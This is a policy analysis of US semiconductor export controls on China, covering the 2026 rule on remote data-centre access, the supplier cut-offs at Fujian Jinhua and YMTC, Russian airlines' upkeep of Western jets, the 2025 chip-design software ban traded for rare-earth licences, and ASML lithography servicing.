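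The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, closes much of this gap by controlling the chips that data centres buy. Anyone who exports or re-exports advanced chips, or transfers them within a country, now needs a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that supplies significant computing power to Chinese companies. A company counts as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China, including Hong Kong. The rule treats Macau and other places under a US arms embargo the same way. The bureau will review applications case by case.

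"Significant" means a combined TPP, the measure in the H200 rule, of more than 12 million. That is about 760 H200s, or 95 eight-chip servers. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours to train its V3 model in 2024, on chips with the H100's arithmetic speed. Training it on 760 such chips would take about five months. The threshold is therefore low enough to hamper the training of large new models while leaving most small customers unaffected.

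A data-centre company can't avoid the threshold just by dividing its chips among several buildings. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), another law firm's account, explains that BIS adds together "linked" data centres, which share work and data as one system. But a Chinese laboratory could rent 700 chips from each of ten unconnected companies. This would be awkward for training one large model, because the chips have to exchange data constantly and connecting the sites could make them count as linked. It would work much better for running finished models, because each site can answer users on its own.

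Satellites could not reliably detect any of these sites, because 760 H100s, at about a kilowatt each, draw less than a tenth of the power that would take. BIS will therefore depend on customer checks, and exporters and data centres must now look for direct and indirect Chinese ownership. Avellar and Grunewald propose audits that compare the capacity a cloud company has supplied with what it has declared.

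Auditors will also need to check what the chips are used for, because the rule exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that picks videos or products for users. The exemption lets companies such as ByteDance keep ordinary business in foreign data centres. But the same chips can often train a language model, and the customer has a strong incentive to describe its work as recommendation.

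The rule's second main part requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the final customer is. BIS considers these countries unusually likely to be used for diversion. American companies' data centres are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports. The rule also formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule and gives chip designers in countries under a licence requirement fewer ways to show a foundry that their chips are unrestricted. Controls are therefore tighter on Singapore and Malaysia, the two routes that worried critics of the weakened foundry rule.

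### Existing data centres and contracts

A data centre that already supplied Chinese companies above the threshold has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. It cannot continue past that date without one, even under a rental contract signed before the rule. The rule separately allows 30 days for some shipments already on their way.

The requirement also covers changes of use. If a data centre bought its chips for local customers and later rents them to a Chinese laboratory, its owner or operator needs a licence. According to Morrison Foerster, this applies even to a company that had no part in the original export.

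An operator that continues without a licence after the 90-day deadline will "face future export restrictions", which means BIS may stop it from buying more American chips. This unusual penalty reflects BIS's limited powers over a data centre whose chips arrived legally and haven't moved since. The threat is serious for a growing company, because its data centre will soon be out of date without new Nvidia chips, but less serious for an operator content to run its present chips until they wear out.

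The legal position of past rentals is also uncertain. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's statements in the rule about earlier data centres with Chinese customers "significant but contestable". BIS's assurance to "bona fide" operators in May does not settle the matter because, as Holland & Knight (2026) pointed out, BIS did not define the term. An operator that relied on the old opinions about cloud computing must now judge whether applying for a licence will draw attention to its earlier business. Companies can comment on the rule until 19 January, only four weeks before the deadline.

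### Effects on laboratories and host countries

The first reports from China suggest that the rule matters. Moonshot, a Beijing AI laboratory, normally releases a major model about every six months. It expects that gap to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If Moonshot's pace depended only on computing power, a doubling of the gap would imply that about half of its computing power is abroad.

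That forecast comes from unnamed sources and concerns a complete cut-off, which has not happened. Existing rentals can continue until February, and BIS may license some of them afterwards. American AI companies are also trying to stop Chinese laboratories from training models on the output of American ones, a technique called distillation. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes the chip rule and the effort against distillation as hitting Chinese developers at the same time, so it will be hard to tell how much of any delay comes from the chip rule.

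Under the rule, data centres in Southeast Asia may lose large Chinese customers. They also now have to wait for licences when they buy chips, while American competitors in the same country do not. At an illustrative rent of $2 an hour per chip, a contract for 10,000 chips brings in about $175 million a year. Some operators will find other customers for that capacity, since computing power is in demand almost everywhere. This will be harder for a local company that built a site specifically for a Chinese customer, and the licence requirement gives potential customers a reason to choose an American cloud company instead.

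Gulf states such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates are not among the five countries, but according to Morrison Foerster, the rule restores older licence requirements for groups of countries that include them. The main change for a Gulf operator is that it must also keep its Chinese customers below the threshold or get permission to serve them. A country whose AI plans depend on a steady supply of Nvidia chips may find that acceptable.

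The Commerce Department has also threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower standing in the American control system. A small exporting country such as Singapore would have to take the threat of import restrictions seriously, even if only a few companies had broken the rules. BIS could obtain cooperation more easily if it offered something in return, such as faster licences for data centres that accept location checks and outside audits.

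Much also depends on what Chinese companies do with the work they can no longer run abroad. Huawei doesn't have enough processors to replace a large loss of rented capacity. A laboratory could turn to smugglers or apply to buy H200s, which Washington already permits. If the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong exist, the Chinese government could make up for much of the loss by letting them into the mainland.

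## What happened when suppliers withdrew engineers and parts from Fujian Jinhua, YMTC and Russian airlines

Chip factories depend on outside support far more than data centres do, and American toolmakers have withdrawn that support from two large Chinese memory factories. Fujian Jinhua had barely begun production when they left in 2018, and within months it was running out of materials. Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC) was already producing in volume when it lost the same suppliers in 2022, and it has since become one of the world's largest makers of flash memory.

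### Fujian Jinhua in 2018

Local authorities in Fujian set up Jinhua in February 2016 to make DRAM, the working memory of computers and phones. The company had no manufacturing process of its own, so in May it hired UMC, a Taiwanese chipmaker, to develop one. Jinhua started building a factory in July, well before the process was ready, according to AnandTech's *U.S. Government Indicts Chinese DRAM Maker JHICC on Industrial Espionage*. Micron, the American memory maker, sued both companies in December 2017. It alleged that UMC had lured engineers away from Micron's Taiwanese operations and that the engineers had taken about 900 files with them, according to Brown and Lim (2018) in *SinoTech*.

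The United States put Jinhua on the Entity List on 30 October 2018, with a presumption that export license applications would be denied. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Addition of Fujian Jinhua Integrated Circuit Company, Ltd* (2018) gave as one reason that the company was "nearing completion of substantial production capacity". According to Bloomberg's *The Chipmaker Caught in U.S. Assault on China's Tech Ambitions*, Jinhua had about 1,000 employees and a pilot line producing 5,000 usable wafers a month, and was within months of a deadline to begin full-scale production of about 60,000.

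Staff from Applied Materials left on the day Washington announced the ban. KLA and Lam Research recalled their engineers too. ASML, although Dutch, pulled out within days and abandoned its work on a second production line. UMC suspended its research for Jinhua on 31 October. Many of Jinhua's employees found out only after the foreign staff had left.

The pilot line lasted longer than the expansion. In November trucks were still bringing chemicals to the site, the Beijing toolmaker Naura was still shipping equipment, and managers were looking for other machines in Japan and South Korea. But Jinhua could not replace the imported materials it depended on. The *Financial Times* reported in January 2019 that Jinhua would stop production in March because those materials were running out, according to Tom's Hardware's *Fujian Jinhua Reportedly Stopping Production Months After US Killed Exports*.

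By then Jinhua was also losing the engineers who knew the process. UMC had sent about 300 to work on it. Clarke's *UMC backs away from China DRAM venture* reported that the first group to leave the project numbered about 140, and Silicon UK's *Chinese Chip Giant Fujian Jinhua To Cease DRAM Production After US Ban* reported that more than 200 had returned to Taiwan.

Losing the toolmakers' engineers stopped the expansion at once, while the existing line could run for about five months on stored materials. This is weak evidence of how long a full-scale factory could run without service, because a pilot line uses few materials and its output doesn't have to be sold at a profit.

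It is unclear how long Jinhua stood idle. In April 2024 *The Information* reported that it had joined a Huawei-led group trying to make high-bandwidth memory. That November, DIGITIMES's *China's DDR4 price war disrupts global DRAM market* named Jinhua among the Chinese companies expanding production of DDR4, an older type of ordinary memory. DIGITIMES also said it had "recently emerged from US sanctions". This may refer to its acquittal by an American court in February 2024 on charges of stealing Micron's secrets, but an acquittal does not take a company off the Entity List.

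The cut-off kept Jinhua out of the market for years, but other Chinese companies continued to grow. In 2018 Bloomberg counted three Chinese national champions in memory chips: Jinhua, YMTC and the company now called CXMT. By the end of 2025 CXMT had 7.67% of the world DRAM market, according to Caixin Global (2026). The ban also cost American industry sales. Two weeks after it took effect, Applied Materials issued a weak sales forecast, in part because it had counted on "meaningful" sales to Jinhua.

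### Chinese buying of tools and parts in 2022 and 2023

In the last weeks before the American rules took effect on 12 October 2022, YMTC tried to buy all the equipment and spare parts it could from its American suppliers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chip Toolmakers Cut Off China's YMTC*. Nobody has confirmed how much it obtained. The rules also covered services, so American engineers could not install whatever had arrived.

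Other Chinese companies began rushing to buy ahead of the Japanese and Dutch controls in early 2023. Pan's *South China Morning Post* article *Tech war* quoted an industry insider who said that one large Beijing equipment company had "filled several large warehouses" with materials and components, some of which no American rule yet covered. A Tokyo-based buyer said that some customers were ordering more than their production plans required.

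Trade figures did not show the rush at first. China imported 4,789 pieces of chipmaking equipment in December 2022, 35.3% fewer than a year earlier. *Tech War or Phony War?* (Fuller, 2023), a study of the controls on chipmaking equipment, reports that orders then surged in the third quarter of 2023. Some of these orders were last-minute purchases of Dutch and Japanese machines. But Applied Materials and Lam Research also sold a lot that quarter, and a source close to the American toolmakers told Fuller that BIS was approving licences widely.

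YMTC probably got little of this American equipment. BIS put it on the Entity List in December 2022 and treated its applications much more strictly than those of SMIC and CXMT. So its stock of American machines and parts must date mostly from before the cut-off, unless it found indirect suppliers.

SMIC certainly used such suppliers. Fuller describes "third-party" vendors, some of them probably SMIC's own subsidiaries, that ordered spare parts for its advanced factory in Shanghai. One was next to SMIC's factory in Beijing. SMIC also ordered machines for its older factories that only the Shanghai one could plausibly use. A factory can therefore have access to many more parts than it stores itself, because less restricted factories can buy parts legally and pass them on. This is hard to prevent without a countrywide control on parts.

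### YMTC without American engineers

YMTC makes NAND flash, a type of memory that keeps its data when the power is off. Modern NAND flash stacks memory cells in layers, and more layers mean more storage on the same area of silicon. YMTC began mass production of 128-layer chips in 2021 and 232-layer chips in 2022, according to Caixin Global (2026). The American rule covered equipment for chips with 128 layers or more, so it applied to the products YMTC's future depended on.

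Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research stopped sales and service. ASML told its American employees, but not its other staff, to stop supporting customers in China. Tom's Hardware expected that YMTC would eventually have to reduce or even end production if its own employees could not install new tools and repair the old ones.

In January 2023, press reports said that YMTC was preparing to lay off up to a tenth of its staff. Its parent company lost 19.18 billion yuan that year on revenue of 18.74 billion, according to *YMTC parent seeks 33 billion yuan in Shanghai IPO after profit surge* (Nordqvist, 2026). Memory prices were very low worldwide in 2023, and YMTC's foreign competitors lost money too, so we can't tell from these figures how much damage the cut-off did.

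YMTC also had trouble replacing worn parts. Lam Research had made much of its etching equipment, and Pan reported in a later *Tech war* article that YMTC was working urgently with Chinese suppliers to copy the parts it could no longer buy from Lam. These included electrostatic chucks, which hold a wafer in place while a machine etches it or coats it with a thin film. One source called the effort a matter of life or death for the company. In June 2023, YMTC's chairman, Chen Nanxiang, suggested that suppliers who could no longer keep their equipment running should "buy back" the machines.

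YMTC could afford to search for replacements because state-backed investors had put in $7 billion earlier that year, about two and a half times its 2023 loss. The national chip fund and local state investors added more capital in 2024, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese Flash Memory Chip Giant YMTC Starts Mainland IPO Preparations*.

### Chinese etching and deposition machines

Memory with more layers needs more etching and more thin-film deposition. Fuller gives the shares of YMTC's etching equipment purchases in 2021, the last full year before the controls.

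| Supplier | Country | Share of YMTC's etching purchases, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Lam Research | United States | 46% |
| Tokyo Electron | Japan | 17.9% |
| Applied Materials | United States | 11.3% |
| AMEC | China | 8.5% |
| Naura | China | 7.5% |
| E-Town | China | 4.7% |

The cut-off therefore removed the suppliers of 57% of these purchases. Chinese companies had supplied just under 21%. In deposition, the only two Chinese suppliers, Naura and Piotech, had a combined 10.1%. These shares at least gave Chinese suppliers a base to grow from, and YMTC's engineers already knew the Chinese machines.

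Two years later, in September 2024, TechNode reported, citing Bloomberg and the chip analysts TechInsights, that machines from AMEC, Naura and Piotech were taking over major production steps at YMTC. YMTC still relied on important tools from ASML and Lam. Its newest chips also had more defects, and a smaller share of them worked. The lower yield would raise the cost of each working chip, since YMTC must also pay to process the ones that fail.

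YMTC went further in 2025 with a trial line that used only Chinese tools. Some analysts thought the line could help YMTC double its output by the end of 2026 and exceed 15% of the world market. Tom's Hardware considered that too optimistic because the line was meant for testing machines.

YMTC's third factory is a better measure of progress because the company built it for volume production. By April 2026, Chinese suppliers had provided more than half of its tools, including equipment for stacking the layers, according to DIGITIMES. This appears to be a count of machines, which can make the Chinese suppliers look stronger than they are, an objection Fuller made to an earlier estimate. If 60% of the machines in a factory are Chinese and each costs half as much as a foreign one, Chinese machines account for 43% of the spending.

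Chinese suppliers have replaced foreign ones much less in other kinds of machine. Fuller found in 2023 that Chinese companies had no commercial presence in lithography and very little in the machines that inspect and measure wafers. Factories use inspection to find the causes of faulty chips, so losing KLA, the American specialist in this equipment, may have contributed to YMTC's defects, although the new Chinese etching machines would be enough to explain the defects too.

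### YMTC's output in 2026

YMTC has become very profitable. Its parent earned 33.38 billion yuan in the first quarter of 2026, more than twice its profit for the whole of 2025. That is poor evidence that the factory runs well, because the price of memory had soared. According to Baptista, who reported on the company's prospectus for Reuters, its average selling price was 173% above the 2025 average, or 2.73 times as high. Revenue was 47.04 billion yuan, against an average of 15.8 billion a quarter in 2025, or 2.98 times as much. The change in volume is therefore roughly

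2.98 ÷ 2.73 = 1.09

YMTC sold about 9% more memory than in an average quarter of 2025, if its product mix stayed the same. Almost all of the rest of its revenue growth came from higher prices.

Capacity also grew, but modestly. China Daily quotes a broker's figure of 140,000 wafers a month for the second quarter of 2025. By August 2026 the factory's two working phases could make about 160,000, according to Caixin Global. In the stockpile equation, this means YMTC was adding machines faster than it lost them. The loss rate is unknown, but if YMTC had lost 5% of its capacity over that period for lack of parts, it would have had to add 27,000 wafers a month to reach 160,000. YMTC used 98% of its capacity in the first quarter, according to it-daily's *YMTC Aims to Become the World's Largest NAND Manufacturer*, but this doesn't rule out losses, because a company can leave broken machines out of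 that calculation.

YMTC's share of the market rose faster than its capacity. It had 13% of world NAND revenue in the first quarter of 2026, up from 8% a year earlier, and 14% of shipments in the second quarter, close to the share of more than 15% that analysts had forecast by the end of the year. Its third factory is due to start production by the end of 2026 and will eventually add capacity for 100,000 wafers a month, though DIGITIMES expects it to reach only half of that in 2027. By comparison, Samsung had capacity for about 410,000 wafers a month in 2025.

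Some signs suggest that YMTC's technology advanced more slowly. The company went from 128 layers to 232 in about a year, but its latest architecture still had 232 in September 2024. Its current generation has 294, made by joining a block of 150 layers to one of 144. However, each increase is harder than the last, even for a company that can buy any machine. Fuller was wrong to expect in 2023 that strict licensing would stall YMTC's progress, but with full access to American tools, YMTC would probably have grown sooner and wasted fewer wafers.

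### Why one factory stopped and the other grew

The two companies differed in almost every respect that could matter.

| | Jinhua, October 2018 | YMTC, October 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Stage of production | Pilot line, 5,000 wafers a month | Volume production |
| Parts and materials | Materials for about five months | Tools and parts bought in advance, amount unknown |
| Trained staff | About 1,000, reliant on some 300 UMC engineers | Engineers experienced in the company's own process |
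| ASML | Left within days | Withdrew support by its American staff |
| State money | Plant of about $6 billion with local government finance | $7 billion from state-backed investors after the cut-off |
| Product | DRAM | NAND |

State money is the easiest of these to rule out as the main explanation, because both Jinhua and YMTC had it. Jinhua's backers could pay for more machines but could not make anyone deliver or install them. YMTC may still have needed the money, because without it the company would have struggled to pay new suppliers in a year when its losses exceeded its revenue.

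The timing of Jinhua's closure is some evidence that a shortage of imported materials stopped production. The line kept running after the toolmakers left, and reports attributed its closure to the shortage. But UMC's engineers were leaving during the same months, and Jinhua might have had to stop without them even with enough materials.

YMTC's experience shows that an established flash-memory factory can survive the loss of American service. It is unclear how much the advance purchases helped, because nobody outside the company knows what it bought or how long the parts lasted. The case also doesn't show whether a factory could survive losing Dutch and Japanese service, because YMTC may have kept much of it. Tokyo Electron was YMTC's second-largest supplier of etching equipment in 2021, and McGuire testified that Dutch and Japanese staff were still working in advanced Chinese factories in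 late 2025.

The effects of production stage and staff skill are impossible to separate with only these two cases. Engineers learn to repair machines and correct a process by running them every day. YMTC's engineers had done so for years, while Jinhua's staff were still learning from UMC.

YMTC had two further advantages. It was cut off in 2022, by which time Chinese toolmakers had improved. Their share of Chinese foundries' purchases of deposition equipment rose from 8.5% in 2020 to 25% in the first ten months of 2022. YMTC might not have survived the same cut-off in 2018. It also makes flash memory, which doesn't need the most advanced lithography. SMIC's processors do need it, so YMTC's success is a weak guide to what would happen if SMIC lost ASML's engineers.

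These cases suggest that a government trying to limit a rival's capacity should act before a factory reaches volume production. Suppliers' withdrawal at that stage prevents new capacity and leaves the factory with few experienced people who can adapt. Later withdrawal mostly makes existing capacity more expensive to run, and it gives domestic toolmakers a large customer that has to help them improve. The chance to act early is also shrinking, because foreign suppliers provided less than half of the machines at YMTC's third factory.

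### Western airliners in Russia

Russian airlines have gone without official support for longer than YMTC. In March 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, Airbus and Boeing stopped supplying them with parts and technical advice. The airlines were then operating about 640 Airbus and Boeing jets, according to the aviation data company Cirium. They kept most of these jets, including hundreds that belonged to foreign leasing companies.

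The Russian government advised the airlines to dismantle some aircraft so that the others could fly until at least 2025. Reuters reported in August 2022 that Aeroflot was taking parts from several jets, including a nearly new Airbus A350. The airlines also kept importing parts through middlemen in countries such as the United Arab Emirates, Turkey and China. Reuters later found customs records of at least $1.2 billion in aircraft parts that reached them this way between May 2022 and June 2023, or nearly $2 million for each of the 640 jets.

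Russian airlines' passenger numbers fell from about 111 million in 2021 to 95 million in 2022, then recovered to roughly 111 million in 2024. Some of the fall came from the closure of foreign airspace rather than the withdrawal of parts.

The safety record is harder to judge. Between the start of the sanctions and the middle of 2025, no passenger died in a crash of a Western-built jet flown by a Russian airline. But a Ural Airlines Airbus A320 landed in a field after a hydraulic fault in September 2023, and Russian journalists counted more technical incidents in 2024 than in 2023. The lack of fatal crashes is also weak evidence of safety, because such crashes are rare everywhere. If the normal rate were one in 3 million flights and the fleet made 600,000 flights a year, the expected number in three years would be 0.6. Even at twice the normal risk, there would be a 30% chance of no fatal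 crash in that time.

A lithography machine is harder to keep running than an airliner. Thousands of similar Airbus and Boeing jets are in service, supported by a large trade in used parts. ASML has sold far fewer machines, to far fewer owners, many of whom depend on American suppliers and would not risk selling parts to a banned factory. A lithography machine also has to be serviced in the factory, whereas a jet can fly abroad for an overhaul. The machine has to be extremely precise, so a slightly unsuitable part can ruin wafers even while it keeps running. The American rules of October 2023 use an alignment error of 2.4 nanometres as a threshold.

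A chip factory can take risks that an airline can't, because when a lithography machine fails, the owner loses wafers and working time but nobody is in danger. The owner can use a worn part until too many chips fail, assign the machine to less demanding layers, or strip one machine to repair several others. A factory without service would therefore be more likely to lose output gradually than to shut down suddenly, and outsiders would have trouble seeing the decline.

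## The 2025 cut-off of chip-design software and China's rare-earth reply

Most chip designers rent their software and need regular updates, so they also depend on their suppliers after delivery. In May 2025 the United States told the three leading suppliers to stop selling design software to China without a licence. It withdrew the order 40 days later as part of a deal over rare earths, a group of metals used in strong magnets and other products.

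### What design software needs after installation

Engineers use electronic design automation (EDA) software to turn a description of what a chip should do into circuits and a layout. The software then simulates the chip, tests its timing and power use, and checks that a factory can make it. Mistakes are expensive because the factory has to start over to make a corrected chip. Siemens found that only 14% of new designs worked at the first attempt, down from 24% two years earlier, according to TrendForce's *China Revenue at Risk as U.S. Curbs Slam EDA Giants* (2025).

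Many of these checks rely on a process design kit, a set of files in which a foundry describes its transistors and layout rules. Software companies such as Cadence work with foundries to develop the kits. When a foundry changes its process, designers need a new kit, and they may need a newer version of the software to use it.

Most Cadence licences last two to three years and include updates. A small portion are perpetual but give no right to new technology. Synopsys's contracts last two to three and a half years, and the company issues a new licence key every year, according to a Chinese report cited in TrendForce's *Synopsys Reportedly Resumes Limited Sales in China* (2025). Without a valid key, the software stops working. Even a paying customer can nearly lose access. In *Resolved* (2025), CAEN, the University of Michigan's engineering computing service, warned users that its Synopsys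 licences would expire at midnight on 30 April. CAEN had already renewed them but was still waiting for the new files, so Synopsys granted a six-day extension.

| What a designer needs | Can a customer store it in advance? |
|---|---|
| Installed program | Yes, in its current version |
| Licence key | Only until it expires, often within a year |
| Updates and fixes | Only those already released |
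| Process design kit | Yes, but it goes out of date when the foundry changes its process |
| Licensed circuit blocks | Yes, though Cadence generally licenses them for specific designs |
| Help from the supplier's engineers | No, apart from saved documents |

Updates are a form of servicing for both design software and lithography machines, and the 2025 order treated them that way. The law firm Kirkland explained in *BIS Takes Aim at Chinese Semiconductor Industry With Novel Export Controls Approach* (2025) that Chinese companies could keep using installed copies of the software, but suppliers could not provide updates, patches or other services.

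### Forty days of restrictions

BIS sent is-informed letters to Cadence and Siemens on 23 May and to Synopsys on 29 May. According to Cadence's regulatory filing, quoted by TipRanks, its letter required a licence for any sale involving a party in China or a Chinese military user elsewhere. BIS cited the risk of military use. Earlier restrictions had mostly covered software for the most advanced chips.

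The six days between the letters gave customers a chance to stockpile the latest Synopsys programs and circuit blocks, though not next year's licence key. Caixin's *Major Chip Design Software Firms Block China Downloads* (2025) cites a source at a Chinese design company who said on 29 May that customers could no longer download Cadence's software or Siemens's Calibre but could still access Synopsys's software.

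Synopsys then stopped all sales in China and closed its support website to everyone in the country, including local employees of multinational companies, according to DIGITIMES. Chinese companies could log in again after a call between Presidents Trump and Xi on 5 June, Tom's Hardware reported. By 12 June Synopsys had resumed selling some hardware and circuit blocks to existing customers, but not its main design programs.

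BIS withdrew the letters on 2 July. The next day Siemens announced in *A statement from Tony Hemmelgarn* (Hemmelgarn, 2025) that it had restored full access and resumed sales and support. Ning (2025) noted in *Chinese Chipmakers See Relief as US Lifts EDA Tool Curbs* that companies on the Entity List still needed licences. Ning also wrote that the relief covered only software for 28-nanometre and older processes, but the suppliers mentioned no such limit in their announcements.

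Customers with working installations could continue most of their existing projects during these weeks, but starting new ones was harder because they could not buy more software. Sassine Ghazi, the chief executive of Synopsys, told investors in September that the restrictions had "disrupted design starts in China".

### What the cut-off cost the suppliers

China provided 16% of Synopsys's revenue and 12% of Cadence's in their 2024 financial years, about $1.5 billion in total. The dependence of Siemens's design-software business on China is harder to measure because the business is part of a much larger group. Siemens's Calibre program, which checks finished designs before manufacture, has over 70% of its market, according to a Chinese report cited by TrendForce.

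In the 2025 financial year, Synopsys's revenue from China fell from $990 million to $814 million, which was 11.5% of its total revenue, according to *Segment Disclosure*, which reproduces figures from its annual report. But three-quarters of that fall came in the six months before the letters, according to quarterly figures from OpenCapital.

| Quarter ending | Synopsys's revenue from China | Change from a year earlier |
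|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | $174 million | −28% |
| April 2025 | $158 million | −29% |
| July 2025 (includes the cut-off) | $247 million | −7% |
| October 2025 | $236 million | −9% |
| January 2026 | $211 million | +21% |

Synopsys's revenue from China was 57% higher in the quarter of the cut-off than in the quarter before. The restrictions applied to the company for only 34 of the quarter's 92 days, and some of the revenue probably came from contracts customers had signed earlier.

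Synopsys's revenue from circuit blocks fell by about 8% from a year earlier, to $428 million. The company also cut its annual earnings forecast from about $15.15 a share to $12.78, according to SiliconANGLE's *Shares of Synopsys crater after export restrictions derail China sales* (2025). Ghazi put this down only partly to the export restrictions, and also blamed problems at a large foundry customer and some of the company's own decisions.

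The cut-off also made customers more cautious. According to TrendForce's *Synopsys Reportedly to Cut 10% Staff by FY26* (2025), Synopsys said customers hesitated to sign multi-year contracts because they doubted whether they could finish their chips. That gives them a good reason to try Chinese software. But Chinese suppliers such as Empyrean and Primarius still lagged in tools for the newest transistors, and Caixin's *U.S. Lifts Export Ban on Chip Design Software to China* (2025) puts domestic firms' market share at under 10%.

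There is little evidence so far of a lasting move to Chinese software. In *Synopsys Q3 FY 2025*, an analysis from the consultancy Futurum, Wang (2025) expected Synopsys to keep its lead in China. The revenue figures are consistent with that, although from July 2025 they include Ansys, an engineering-software company Synopsys had just bought. They also can't show whether customers had begun testing Chinese programs alongside American ones.

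### How fast unsupported software loses value

The cut-off ended before many licence keys could expire. Assuming that each Synopsys key lasts a year and renewal dates are spread evenly, about 9% (34 ÷ 365) of the keys in China would have expired by 2 July if BIS had treated a new key as a prohibited service. The Chinese report on Synopsys's contracts instead predicted that the company would keep issuing keys until each contract ended. With three-year contracts, only 3% of customers would have lost access by then.

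| Length of cut-off | Copies disabled if no new keys arrive | Copies disabled if keys arrive until the contract ends |
|---|---|---|
| 34 days | 9% | 3% |
| 6 months | 50% | 17% |
| 1 year | 100% | 33% |
| 3 years | 100% | 100% |

A long cut-off could therefore disable nearly all legally rented copies within one to three years. The same Chinese report said that customers could keep using the tools after their contracts ended, but this would require a perpetual licence or a copy with the licence check bypassed. Illegal copying could make the real losses much smaller than the table suggests.

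Huawei has been tested for longer. American companies have needed a licence to supply it since 2019, yet it was still releasing new Ascend processors in 2026. According to Caixin, Huawei and several Chinese software firms had developed design tools for 14-nanometre and older chips by March 2023. SMIC makes Ascends with a more advanced 7-nanometre process, so those tools can't fully explain how Huawei kept designing them. It may also have used old foreign copies, newer domestic tools or software obtained through other companies. A design firm with less money and fewer engineers would probably cope less well.

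### Rare-earth licences in exchange for software

China refines more than 90% of the world's rare earths, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). Since April 2025, China has required export licences for seven of them, including dysprosium and terbium, which manufacturers use in magnets for electric cars, wind turbines and missiles.

Washington thought China was approving rare-earth export licences too slowly, violating the spirit of the May trade truce. Trivium China's *US lifts ban on EDA software sales to China* (2025) describes the software ban as a response to the delays and probably a negotiating tactic. Tech Monitor reported that the ban was part of a broader American directive that also restricted chipmaking chemicals and cancelled some existing licences.

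The ban remained in place after talks in London in June. On 27 June China's commerce ministry said the two sides had agreed that China would review and approve export applications and the United States would cancel restrictive measures. BIS withdrew its letters five days later. Jacobs's *US lifts chip design software export ban to China* similarly describes faster Chinese approvals in return for software and other technology.

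China had another source of leverage over Synopsys. The *Financial Times* reported in June that China's competition regulator was delaying approval of the company's $35 billion purchase of Ansys. Synopsys completed the purchase on 17 July, about two weeks after BIS withdrew the letters.

The United States removed its new restriction completely, while China promised faster approvals but kept its licensing system, which was still in force in December 2026. Chinese officials can therefore slow approvals again at any time without announcing a new rule. The deal also weakened BIS's stated reason for the letters, since the risk that the Chinese military would use the software had not changed in 40 days.

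### The October 2025 rules and the truce

China went much further in October 2025, announcing controls on five more rare earths (holmium, erbium, thulium, europium and ytterbium), on some equipment and technology for processing them, and on certain battery materials and industrial diamonds. Like the American foreign direct product rule, the controls also covered products made abroad, if they were made with Chinese rare earths. A manufacturer in Japan or the Netherlands could therefore need Chinese permission to sell its products.

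In November 2025, after a summit between Trump and Xi in South Korea, China paused the October measures for a year. On 9 November 2026 it extended the pause, but only until 10 January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). On 24 November it extended a separate suspension of restrictions on sales of gallium, germanium and other minerals to the United States. Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027* (2026) gives the new expiry date as 27 January 2027.

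The American rule on remote access to chips took effect on 19 November, between these two extensions. China granted the second extension anyway, so a new American control does not always lead to immediate retaliation over minerals. But both suspensions are due to expire before 17 February, the rule's deadline for existing data centres, and China can still respond by letting either one lapse.

### Should secure mineral supplies come first?

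The software ban shows the risk of starting a control that a government can't sustain. If a rival has 1,000 foreign chipmaking machines and withdrawing service disables 10% of them a year, a 40-day ban would disable only about 11. Every other factory would also learn that it needs to store parts and find new suppliers.

Mineral reserves would give a government more time. A country that uses C tonnes of a mineral each month, can get A tonnes from outside China and has a reserve of R tonnes can hold out for

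R ÷ (C − A) months

A reserve of 720 tonnes would last 12 months if monthly use were 100 tonnes and other supplies provided 40 tonnes a month. If other supplies rose to 70 tonnes a month, it would last 24 months. A year would be long enough for annual software keys to expire, but probably too short for a ban on servicing factories to work, since YMTC was still adding capacity more than three years after American toolmakers left. Allies would need reserves too, because China could also withhold minerals from the Dutch and Japanese companies that would have to stop servicing the machines.

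The opposing view is that waiting makes the problem harder. If the rival buys 200 more machines a year, a three-year delay lets its stock grow from 1,000 to 1,600, ignoring wear. A complete ban on sales and service would then take about four and a half years, at the same 10% annual loss rate, to bring the stock back to 1,000. If the ban had started at once and held, the rival would have about 460 machines left by then. The delay also gives Chinese toolmakers time to improve, and it is unclear when mineral supplies would count as secure.

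China's leverage may also weaken with use. Each interruption gives foreign buyers a reason to pay for new mines and refineries, just as the software ban gave Chinese designers a reason to look for domestic tools. But new refineries take time to build, and a shortage of magnets can stop a car factory long before a lack of servicing stops a chip factory. If a confrontation started now, the United States and its allies would probably feel the pressure first.

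That is a strong argument for building reserves before banning servicing entirely, but a weaker one for leaving sales unrestricted in the meantime. Governments could cap deliveries of spare parts at each factory's normal rate of use and limit purchases of new machines. China might retaliate against these limits too, but it would have less reason to risk losing its mineral customers because its existing factories would keep running.

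## Servicing and spare parts for ASML's lithography machines in China

Limits on spare parts would probably damage lithography more than any other stage of Chinese chipmaking. In 2025 Chinese suppliers provided more than 40% of the etching and deposition equipment that the country's factories bought but only 18% of the lithography equipment, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*. A factory that loses an etching machine can often buy a Chinese one, as YMTC did, but a factory that loses an immersion DUV machine almost always has to go to ASML, which holds an estimated 98.7% of that market.

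### How an immersion machine prints a 7-nanometre chip

A machine called a coater covers the wafer with resist, a light-sensitive chemical. In the lithography machine, or scanner, a laser sends pulses of ultraviolet light through a mask, a plate that carries the pattern for one layer. A lens shrinks the pattern and projects it onto the wafer, while a moving platform called the stage holds the wafer in position. The coater then develops the resist, and the wafer is ready for etching.

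The film of water in an immersion machine lets light reach the wafer at steeper angles, which makes finer lines possible:

narrowest line = k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The wavelength is 193 nanometres. The numerical aperture, which measures the range of angles the lens can use, is 1.35 in the best immersion machines. The factor k depends on the mask, the resist and the factory's skill, but for repeated lines it can't go below 0.25 in a single exposure. The narrowest possible line is therefore about 36 nanometres wide. With gaps of the same width between them, the lines repeat every 72 nanometres.

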